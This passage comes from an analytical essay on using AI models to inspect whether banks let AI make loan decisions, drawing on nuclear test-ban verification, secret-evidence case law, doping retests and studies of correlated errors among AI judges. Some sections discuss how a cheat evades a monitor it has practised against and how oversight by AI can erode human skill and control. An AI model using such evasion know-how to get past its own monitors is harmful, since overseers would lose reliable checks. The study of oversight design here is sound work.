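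The banks could instead use two inspectors at once. If each misses 20 per cent of cheats and their errors are independent, both miss only 4 per cent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether AI models err independently by asking nine of them, from seven developers, to judge how pairs of sentences relate. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates how many independent votes k judges are worth with the formula

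k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation. Nine judges come out at about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. On the same measure, panels of people scored between 4.0 and 5.8. The items included many on which people disagree, as they would about an officer's ambiguous remark.

If two inspectors that each miss a share m of cheats had the same correlation, both would miss

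m² + φm(1 − m) = 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16 ≈ 10 per cent

That is two and a half times the figure for independent inspectors. The two inspectors would also falsely accuse the same bank more often. If one bank in ten cheats and both inspectors flag Bank A, the probability that Bank A is guilty is 97 per cent with independent errors, but only 79 per cent with this correlation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement between models. Three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while people's forecasting errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), like Kim and colleagues, finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

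Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

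Bank B would probably gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another AI reader. A payroll check or a confidential line for staff can also fail, but not by misreading an email that the first AI misread. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six "largely independent" layers for checking how states use large numbers of AI chips, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor them from outside, interviews and whistleblower programmes. The independence is their judgement, since nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates both as likely to be effective.

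### Deterring a cheat without always catching it

Bank A will keep the rule if cheating costs it more on average than it gains. Write G for its yearly gain from cheating and F for the fine after a verdict of "not compliant". If it cheats, it can expect G − dF, and if it complies, it can still expect to lose fF to false alarms. Complying is therefore the better choice when

(d − f)F > G

If a party would gain $20 million from cheating, and the inspector has a detection rate of 30 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, any fine above $80 million is enough to deter it. With a detection rate of 80 per cent and the same false alarm rate, about $27 million would be enough.

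Raising the fine alone can't make up for a very weak inspector, because honest banks sometimes pay it too. An $80 million fine costs an honest bank $4 million a year on average, which is tolerable if the agreement is worth $10 million a year to it. But at a 10 per cent detection rate, the fine would have to be $400 million, and an honest bank would expect to lose $20 million a year. With these figures, the agreement is worth signing only if the detection rate is more than three times the false alarm rate. These calculations assume the fines go to a third party. If each bank received the other's fines, the losses from false alarms would cancel out on average, but Bank B would profit from every accusation against Bank A.

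Losing the agreement can also be a penalty. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause the development of advanced AI. In his main example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. When the chance of timely discovery is c, a secret advance doesn't pay if

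1.0c + 3.2(1 − c) ≤ 2.5

so c needs to be only about 32 per cent.

At that level, however, 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed if a country tried them. Gan's formulas imply that reducing this to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, or roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the percentages aren't estimates for any real treaty, but they show that two parties might be able to afford an inspector that discourages cheating but not one that keeps them safe if deterrence fails. Two banks could accept that, since a year of undetected cheating costs the victim $30 million, but rival states might not if they feared that the other would gain a decisive military advantage.

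The parties also have to discover cheating early enough to act on it. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that resumes after two years needs less than six. The parties would have to detect cheating faster each year to keep the same protection.

Deterrence depends on how likely Bank A thinks it is to be caught. If it has practised against a copy of the inspector and puts its chance of being caught at 2 per cent, a true chance of 30 per cent won't deter it. A fine on the bank may also have little effect on a branch manager who earns a bonus for fast approvals and expects to leave before anyone finds out.

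### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit some of the suspicious sites. The Soviets would allow three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

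Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had already reduced its request from between 12 and 20 visits to between eight and ten, and had hoped that Moscow would move by as much. Khrushchev replied that inspections were generally unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement. TIME's *world test ban chronology* puts the American figure at seven by February. Improvements in seismology may explain part of the drop.

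In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, CIA director John McCone recorded a conversation in which William Foster, the chief American disarmament official, expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union. Foster thought intelligence might rule out as many as half. To sketch the probabilities behind the dispute, suppose that 25 remain, that inspectors visit sites at random and that they always recognise a test site.

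| Secret tests among the 25 events | Chance of finding at least one with three visits | With seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 6 | 58% | 90% |

This roughly fits the view of Foster's staff that the Soviets could probably hide one test or a few, but not a meaningful series. Foster himself thought six visits would be acceptable. Whether a 58 per cent chance of exposing a series of tests is enough depends on how much damage the tests would do, how much the Soviet Union feared exposure, and what would happen without a treaty.

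Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, noted in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting three visits a year for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as five visits anywhere. Bank A could similarly offer unlimited checks of its approval times and payroll but only a few hundred readings of staff messages.

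Wiesner also suspected that Moscow might not want a ban at all, so a compromise on the number of visits might have changed nothing. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August did not cover underground tests, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the United States had no plans to give them up.

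Daley adds that opponents of a ban used real technical doubts. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, though experts disagreed about how practical this was. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made evasion look easy and argued that any remaining chance of it ruled out a treaty. An executive at Bank B who disliked the agreement could argue the same way about officers who consult chatbots on their own phones. The banks could limit such arguments by writing down, before the first inspection, how many delegated loans they are prepared to miss and how often.

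### Why cheats do better than the test suggests

According to a letter on test-ban monitoring in the State Department's published records, if monitors have a three-quarters chance of identifying an explosion of a certain size, a country that wants a three-quarters chance of escaping must set off a much smaller one. Likewise, a cautious bank would have to cheat on a smaller scale than the inspector's own figures suggest. This favours Bank B, but only if it knows how well the inspector does against someone who is trying to escape.

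Tests on honest organisations won't show how often the inspector catches cheating. If volunteers break the rule in five different ways, and the inspector catches four of the methods 95 per cent of the time and the fifth 20 per cent, its average detection rate across the five is 80 per cent. A bank that has studied the inspector will choose the fifth method every time, so the rate that matters to Bank B is 20 per cent.

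Testing the inspector on honest volunteers may also make its false alarm rate look too low. Organisations that volunteer probably keep better records than most, so the inspector has fewer lost files and odd gaps to misinterpret.

### A trial to measure the missing rates

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the checks. Daley wants joint tests in which the parties agree beforehand on what a cheat could do, disclose who pays, have others repeat the work and publish the margins of error. For an AI inspector, such a trial could work like this:

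1. Twenty volunteer organisations each provide six teams that make many similar decisions. The teams work for three months on realistic test cases, so that no real customer suffers.
2. A neutral organiser randomly tells 60 teams to keep the rule and 60 to break it, some by letting an AI decide 1 per cent of cases and others 10 or 50 per cent.
3. Thirty of the rule-breaking teams get help from specialists in hiding violations. The specialists have a copy of the inspector to practise on and earn a bonus for every clean verdict.
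4. Two inspectors from different developers read each team's records without knowing its instructions, and do so again the following quarter.
5. The organiser compares the verdicts with what the teams did, and counts "unable to tell" separately.

The organiser would need its own evidence of what happened, such as screen recordings that the inspectors never see, because some people in the honest teams will use AI anyway. It shouldn't use another AI to mark the verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would give the same ones.

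Inspecting the same teams' records twice would show whether a second inspection catches cheats that the first one missed. With two inspectors, the banks could measure how often both miss the same cheat, instead of relying on a correlation from tests on pairs of sentences.

Even a test with 120 teams would give only rough estimates. If the inspector falsely accused none of the 60 honest teams, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. If it caught nine of the 30 teams with expert help, its observed detection rate would be 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. Across that range, if one bank in ten cheated and the false alarm rate were 5 per cent, a flagged bank's chance of being guilty would be between 27 and 52 per cent. The true uncertainty would be larger, since teams in the same organisation tend to keep similar records.

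Specialists who earn a $50,000 bonus for fooling the inspector won't try as hard as a bank that saves $20 million a year, and they have three months to prepare instead of several years. The banks should therefore treat the measured detection rate as optimistic. The trial also doesn't measure how many real banks cheat, so Bank B would still have to supply its own estimate.

Daley's example of shared testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI changes too quickly for that, so he recommends short cycles that the parties can revise. Each new version of the inspector and each new method of hiding violations would need another round of testing, so the banks might do best to keep the specialists on contract.

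## How could an accused party contest a verdict when the evidence must stay secret?

Suppose the inspector returns "not compliant" and Bank A thinks the verdict is wrong. Bank A can open every file the inspector read, because the files are its own. But it can't see the inspector's reasoning, because that could teach it how to evade the next inspection. If a dishonest bank learned that the inspector flags any approval made within ten minutes of an officer opening a file, it would tell its officers to wait longer before approving.

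Bank B, by contrast, can't see the files, so if Bank A appeals, Bank B has to accept or reject the result without reading the disputed loans. An arbitrator who has no permission to read them has the same problem.

Courts have dealt with secret evidence for decades, mostly in national security cases, where the government usually holds the evidence and the accused sees little of it. Bank A starts in a better position because it has the files, but they don't help much if it is told only that it delegated too many of its 100,000 loans and not which ones.

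### Special advocates

A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues for the accused in hearings that the accused and their own lawyers can't attend. Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s. Canada adopted its present system after its Supreme Court struck down the previous one in *Charkaoui* (2007). The old system let the government detain and deport non-citizens on evidence that only a judge had tested. The judge saw only what ministers supplied and couldn't know what the accused would have said about it.

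Canada's parliament responded by adding special advocates. *Secrets, fair play and fighting blindfolded* (British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, 2014) describes the next challenge, *Harkat*, which was about whether the advocates made the hearings fair. The Supreme Court upheld the new system in 2014.

The main weakness of Britain's special advocate system is that advocates who have seen the secret evidence can't speak to the accused again without the court's permission. The House of Lords, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), quoted a judge with experience of the system, who wrote that special advocates can usually test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and can suggest innocent explanations. But without instructions from the accused, they can't supply facts that only the accused knows.

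Suppose an advocate for Bank A sees that an officer approved a loan four seconds after opening the file. The advocate could suggest that the officer had read it on paper, but only the officer could produce the printout with her notes in the margin.

A House of Commons committee reported in 2005 that special advocates also lacked the resources of an ordinary legal team and could not call witnesses. They still sometimes win. In 2004 a British tribunal credited a special advocate's cross-examination when it found that the evidence did not support the government's claims against a man known as M.

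The arrangement might suit Bank B better than Bank A. Bank B could appoint an advocate to read Bank A's files and argue that a "compliant" verdict was wrong. The advocate couldn't consult Bank B, but this would matter less because Bank B couldn't explain Bank A's records anyway. A lawyer might not notice that a loan officer's reasons make no sense for a particular kind of borrower, so the advocate would need help from a lending expert who works for neither bank.

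### How specific the accusation must be

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of men Britain had detained as suspected terrorists after the September 2001 attacks. The court held that special advocates could be useful only if the accused knew enough to instruct them effectively. The government could keep its sources and most of its evidence secret if the accusation itself was specific. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could show that he had been somewhere else.

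The court applied this test to nine of the men, with different results:

| What the government had disclosed | Ruling | A similar notice to Bank A |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with named suspects at specific times and places, or purchases of specific equipment (five men) | Enough to answer | "Nobody opened the accounts for loan 48,213 before the approval on 3 March" |
| Evidence of raising or moving money, but not of its alleged link to terrorism (two men) | Not enough | "Approvals at one branch were unusual in March" |
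| Membership of named extremist groups (two men) | Not enough | "Officers routinely approve what the model recommends" |

Later that year, in *AF*, the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts without imprisoning them. It held that a hearing is unfair if the accused is given only general assertions and the case depends decisively on secret evidence, however strong that evidence is.

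Lord Phillips thought judges and special advocates could often tell when disclosure would make no difference. But he thought some suspicious facts would have innocent explanations that a judge couldn't guess, and that people would resent a decision they had no chance to influence. Lord Hoffmann followed the European ruling but believed it was wrong, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to a Fair Hearing, Control Orders and Counter-Terrorism*. He had argued in an earlier case that a minister shouldn't have to choose between revealing secrets and giving up an order that protects the public.

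Baroness Hale had observed in that earlier case that authorities under pressure often discover that they can disclose more than they first thought.

The rule is weaker when less is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), as summarized by Employment Cases Update, the UK Supreme Court allowed secret evidence in an employment claim. Tariq, an immigration officer, had lost his security clearance and alleged discrimination. Most of the judges held that he had no absolute right to a summary of the evidence detailed enough for him to instruct his lawyers. A dispute between two banks over a fine is closer to Tariq's case than to detention without trial, so a court might not insist on a detailed notice. The banks should probably agree to one anyway, since Bank A's staff may need only minutes to correct a mistake that no outsider would notice.

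### When someone refuses to disclose

The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) sets rules for US criminal trials that involve official secrets. The government can ask to replace a secret document with a summary, or with a statement admitting what the document would tend to prove. The judge must agree if the replacement gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

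If the judge refuses and the government still won't disclose the document, the judge normally dismisses the charges, but can choose a milder remedy, such as dropping some of the charges or deciding the disputed point against the government. The government can appeal before deciding whether to reveal the secret or accept the consequences. This protects the defendant well, but a government that would prefer not to bring a case can also end it by threatening to reveal nothing.

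Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had less protection because it faced a presidential order rather than a criminal charge. It had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon, and the President ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the company should have received notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014).

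Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* says the ruling gave Ralls no right to see or rebut classified evidence, or to challenge the President's finding of a threat. If the decisive evidence was classified, Ralls could have answered everything it saw and still lost. But Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government then handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and withheld only parts of two documents as privileged. Much of what it had kept from Ralls therefore did not need to be secret.

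The Court of Justice of the European Union was stricter in *Kadi II* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the United Nations listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Commission had only a summary of the UN's reasons, without the evidence. One of the reasons given was that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, but the summary didn't name the firms or the extremists, or say when this had happened.

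The court found this accusation too vague to answer. The other accusations were specific enough, but the Commission had no evidence to support them. EU judges can read secret evidence themselves, and can give it less weight if the accused had no chance to respond. If the authority doesn't produce the evidence, the judges must ignore any reason they can't confirm from the remaining material. A commentary, *European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017), argues that the ruling left a major gap in the international system of sanctions. Courts may now annul EU sanctions based on intelligence that a country won't share with the EU.

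The banks could copy these rules. If the inspector's operator won't disclose enough for Bank A to answer an accusation, the adjudicator should disregard that accusation. If Bank A won't hand over records it agreed to provide, the adjudicator should decide the point against Bank A.

### The second bottle

When an athlete gives urine for a drug test, officials divide it between two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can ask it to test B and can attend the test or send a representative. If the second test doesn't confirm the first, the case based on that sample normally ends.

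The second test is most useful against mistakes in handling or analysis. In 2006 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared the Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze because the same analyst had worked on both of his samples, which the rules then prohibited. That year, the American sprinter Marion Jones tested positive for the blood-boosting hormone EPO, but her B sample did not confirm it. She admitted a year later that she had used steroids around the time of the 2000 Olympics. Her admission doesn't prove that the first EPO test was right, but it shows that an athlete cleared of one violation may have committed others.

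A second test is also useless if someone has replaced both samples. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and swapped the contents for clean urine. Bank A could deceive any number of inspectors in the same way by forging its records before committing to them.

A retest also requires someone to keep the sample. Canada's Supreme Court heard a second *Charkaoui* case in 2008, in which intelligence officers had destroyed their original interview notes. The Asper Centre's *Charkaoui v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* explains that this compromised the judge's review, because he couldn't see the relevant evidence. Besides making Bank A keep its own files, the contract should therefore delay deletion of the inspector's notes until the time for an appeal has passed.

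### Documents that Iran could not keep

In 2005 the United States showed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents that had supposedly come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on uranium processing, high explosives and a missile warhead that might have been for a nuclear weapon. The IAEA questioned Iran about the documents and showed it some of the material. But in 2008 the agency reported that it had much of the information only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. It had no copies of some documents because the governments that held them had only let its staff look at them.

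Iran responded with 117 pages and called the documents forgeries. It acknowledged that some of the names and places were real, but said the work was for civilian purposes or conventional weapons. The IAEA urged the countries that had supplied the documents to let it share more of them. By 2011 the agency had information from more than ten countries and considered that information credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards, but that these had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills.

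Many of the accusations were specific enough, under the European court's test, for Iran to answer, so the missing copies don't fully explain why the dispute lasted ten years. But their absence let Iran dispute where the documents came from as well as what its scientists had done.

Two banks could avoid much of this problem, because the evidence comes from Bank A's own systems and the nightly commitments show whether it has changed. It would return if Bank B received an anonymous screenshot of a chat at Bank A. The inspector could then look for the original message in the committed records instead of asking Bank A to answer the screenshot. If the message was there, nobody would need to reveal the source. If it wasn't, either the screenshot was fake or Bank A had left the message out of its records, so the adjudicator shouldn't rely on the screenshot alone.

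### An appeal for Bank A

An appeal could have five steps:

| Step | What it leaks | What error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A private notice names the loans at issue | Bank A learns which loans looked suspicious | The inspector confused two files or officers, or missed work done on paper |
| 2. Bank A may add records | The inspector's operator handles more of Bank A's data | The original records lacked context |
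| 3. A second inspector reads the files | Another operator handles Bank A's data | The first model misread something that the second does not |
| 4. A cleared person reads the disputed files and interviews officers | One person remembers some of Bank A's secrets | Both models made the same mistake |
| 5. Both banks receive a narrow published finding | At most two bits | None, but it shows Bank B whether a person confirmed the result |

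The first four steps should happen before Bank B receives any verdict. The banks could release every verdict 60 days after the inspector finishes, so that a delay doesn't reveal an appeal. But if Bank A is cheating and continues during those 60 days, Bank B would lose about $5 million.

Even a notice that lists only loan numbers can show Bank A which delegated loans the inspector missed. Suppose Bank A delegated 60 of the 300 loans in the sample and the inspector noticed only 12. Bank A would learn that the other 48 went unnoticed and could work out what they had in common. To make this harder, the inspector could mix the 12 with 28 loans drawn at random from the rest of the sample and ask Bank A to explain all 40. About five of the extra loans would also be delegated, so Bank A couldn't be sure which ones the inspector had noticed. This protects the inspector only partly, because each delegated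 loan on the list would still have about a 70 per cent chance of being one of the 12.

Bank A might have 14 days to respond with new records, such as an annotated printout, a calendar entry or an email that a borrower had kept. The adjudicator should give most weight to records that outsiders hold or that Bank A had already committed to, because Bank A could have written anything else after receiving the notice.

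The second inspector should be a model from a different developer and shouldn't see the first verdict. It could read the original records alone, then again with Bank A's additions. If it found the bank compliant from the original records alone, the first inspector may have misread the evidence. If it found the bank compliant only after reading the additions, the adjudicator would know to check them carefully.

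If φ is the correlation between the two inspectors' errors, the chance that the second inspector clears a wrongly accused bank is

(1 − φ)(1 − f)

and the chance that it clears a guilty one is

(1 − φ)(1 − d)

The second inspector would clear about 58 per cent of wrongly accused banks and 12 per cent of guilty ones, assuming a detection rate d of 80 per cent, a false alarm rate f of 5 per cent and the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between AI models. The other 42 per cent of wrongly accused banks would still need a person to notice the mistake. Bank A should get only one rerun, because otherwise it could keep asking until an inspector cleared it. These figures don't include the effect of new records, which could help both honest and dishonest banks.

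The banks would choose an adjudicator in advance, much as a court appoints a special master, and impose the same secrecy rules. The adjudicator could read the 12 suspicious loans mixed with 12 others, without knowing which were which, and record a judgment on each before seeing the inspectors' conclusions. At three hours a loan, that would take 72 hours, plus the interviews. If the adjudicator judged that half of the unflagged loans were also delegated, the adjudicator and the inspectors would probably be using different definitions, and the banks would have to settle which one their contract meant.

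**The finding** could take one of four forms: "compliant", "unable to tell", "not compliant, no appeal" or "not compliant, confirmed by the adjudicator". Bank B would never learn that the inspector had flagged its rival if the rival's appeal succeeded. That protects an innocent bank from suspicion, but it also makes it hard to notice when an adjudicator overturns nearly every verdict. If the same adjudicator worked for 20 pairs of banks, a yearly total of successful appeals would expose this pattern without revealing much about any one pair.

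### Who has to prove what

Under the *Kadi II* rule, the authority must prove the accusation, and the accused doesn't have to disprove it. Bank A could hardly prove that no AI decided any of its loans. But the bank holds nearly all the evidence, so letting it wait for others to prove the case would reward it for keeping poor records.

Anti-doping rules deal with a similar problem by presuming that an accredited laboratory did its work properly. If the athlete shows that the laboratory broke the rules in a way that could reasonably have caused the result, the anti-doping body must prove that the breach did not cause it. The body must prove the doping violation itself to a standard higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the one for criminal convictions.

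Laboratories earn that presumption with tested methods and known limits. An AI inspector has no such record yet, so its verdict shouldn't shift the burden of proof onto Bank A. It would be fairer to require Bank A to produce the records listed in the contract, and to reject the accusation unless those records convince the adjudicator that it is true.

Bank B should have the burden if it contests a "compliant" verdict. It might have to offer a specific reason, such as a statement from a former loan officer, and pay for the review if the adjudicator finds nothing wrong. A neutral person should choose which files to check, so that Bank B can't use reviews to identify its rival's customers.

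### When the answer is "unable to tell"

A dishonest bank might aim for "unable to tell", but an honest one could also receive it by accident, so the consequence should depend on the cause:

- If Bank A withheld records that it had agreed to provide, the adjudicator decides the points they concern against it.
- If the law stopped Bank A from handing them over, there is no penalty, and the inspector looks for other evidence such as payroll data.
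- If the inspector failed to read usable records, its operator pays for another inspection.
- If the records are complete but ambiguous, the inspector reads a larger sample, and people investigate if that doesn't settle the matter.

A dishonest bank could still gain from delay, because three more months of delegation would save it $5 million. The contract could require Bank A to deposit that amount with a neutral party until there is a clear verdict. If a later inspection cleared Bank A, it would get the money back and lose only three months' interest, about $62,500 at 5 per cent a year. If the inspection found that Bank A had cheated, Bank B would receive the deposit, which would cover only two thirds of the $7.5 million Bank B had lost from three months of delegation.

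Two rival governments would struggle to agree on who should hold such a deposit. For years, the IAEA reported that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities. The agency had no agreed rule for what should follow, so other governments argued over whether to respond with talks, sanctions or force.

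## Does using an AI inspector repeat the delegation it is meant to police?

Bank A and Bank B want people to decide who gets a loan, yet they would use an AI to judge whether people had made those decisions. An appeal would bring in a human reader, but only after the AI had accused someone, so no person would see most clean verdicts.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to worry about this. It argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these organisations need human workers. Officials have some discretion in applying the law, for example, and soldiers and police can refuse an order. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, the check that comes from needing human workers disappears. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each organisation follows its own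 incentives.

Inspection is one of these jobs. A human inspector might notice that Bank A's officers were exhausted rather than dishonest, or might refuse to sign a report she thought misleading. An AI inspector limited to three possible answers can do neither. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people may need more AI to review AI decisions, so an oversight board could still formally exist but control very little.

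They add that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. If a team of 20 auditors lost two people a year and hired nobody, it would have six left after seven years. By then the banks might be unable to tell whether the inspector was any good, and might have nobody to replace it with.

### The case for letting an AI inspect

Much of the reply comes from the same paper. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, but they expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them. An inspector that caught firms evading the rules would address that weakness. They also want to measure the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, which is close to what the banks' inspector would estimate.

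An inspector could also preserve far more human work than it replaced. Suppose Bank A's officers would rubber-stamp 93,000 loans a year without inspection and 1,000 with it. People would then decide 92,000 more loans a year, which is 276,000 hours of work at three hours each. If the AI replaced ten full-time auditors, people would lose about 17,000 hours of work a year. But hours are a crude measure of influence, because one of the inspector's verdicts can cost a bank $80 million, far more than a loan decision usually can.

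The inspector's task is narrow, too. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. An inspector that answers fixed questions can't lend money, hire anyone or rewrite the contract, and the banks can dismiss it. It also can't misjudge a borrower, which is one of the harms that led the banks to sign.

Because of the volume of records, the banks need an AI to search the messages or find rare violations, but they don't need one to estimate how common delegation is. If Bank A's staff send ten million messages a year and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all would occupy about 49 people full time. But to show that AI decided no more than about 1 per cent of loans, an inspector only needs to check 300 loans chosen at random and find none that AI decided. At three hours a loan, one person could do that in about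 half a year. The better argument for using an AI to make that estimate is that an AI, unlike a person, can forget Bank A's prices afterwards.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The worry about AI inspectors doesn't depend on that assumption, because ordinary office software can already make skilled people forget how to do their work.

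### Whether people keep the skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, a program had calculated annual depreciation on clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery and prepared the tax reports. When the firm retired the program to simplify its computer systems, experienced accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand.

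The firm had taken precautions. The program could explain its calculations, its supplier offered training, and one accountant was responsible for keeping colleagues' knowledge up to date. But the program worked so well that the accountants stopped questioning it. One told the researchers she had seen no danger because the program worked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss.

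They call this "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the ability to solve the problem any other way. Kulveit and colleagues use a similar phrase for institutions. A contract that lets the banks dismiss the inspector at a month's notice may therefore be of little use if nobody can take over its work. The accountants slowly relearned the task by doing it, so the loss wasn't permanent. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* also covers a single firm and draws on interviews with only a few accountants who had lost the skill. The researchers came across the problem by chance, so the case can't show how common it is.

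The medical evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to spot growths in the colon. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they performed without it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, so fatigue could explain the drop. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the patients before and after also differed, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

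In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used a similar AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used it and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors.

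This is evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall to about 23 per cent. Each doctor also did only 69 to 312 examinations with the AI, which is much less exposure than seven years of accounting.

Few people today have the job of establishing whether a human or an AI made a decision, so the banks should perhaps worry more that nobody will learn to do it than that existing experts will lose the skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. According to the review, most such evidence covers minutes to weeks, and researchers have largely inferred the effects on whole organisations.

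*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that losing a skill through delegation can be harmless if the delegate is reliable and people seldom need the skill. Nobody has measured the inspector's reliability, so the first condition hasn't been shown to hold. The second is doubtful too, because the banks would need skilled human readers whenever a bank disputed a verdict.

### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

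Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person finds errors. In the trial of physicians in Pakistan, those who were offered flawed advice from ChatGPT scored 11.6 percentage points lower than the others. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted ChatGPT, it lowered their scores by about 17 points.

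In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when this took extra work. Someone reviewing the inspector's verdict would face an extreme version of that choice, because they could agree just by signing but might need 72 hours with the files to disagree.

Disagreeing with an AI can also be uncomfortable. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of staff who plan radiation treatment with AI, quotes a physicist who described always checking the AI but sometimes doubting themselves "even when I disagree". An auditor who knows the inspector is usually right may have the same doubts, particularly if the evidence is an ambiguous email.

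Other research is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Experts doing a realistic version of their own job showed much weaker bias or none. The set of studies is small, and the radiologists misled by supposed AI suggestions in the mammogram experiment were also experts. Still, the results suggest that trained reviewers with enough time could do better than the worst findings imply.

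Warnings about an AI's reliability can help reviewers catch its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing planted errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. However, the ratings came from three other AI models, so people caught the AI's errors by relying on more AI, much as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. If those models shared an inspector's blind spot, they would rate its mistakes green and the reviewer would get no warning.

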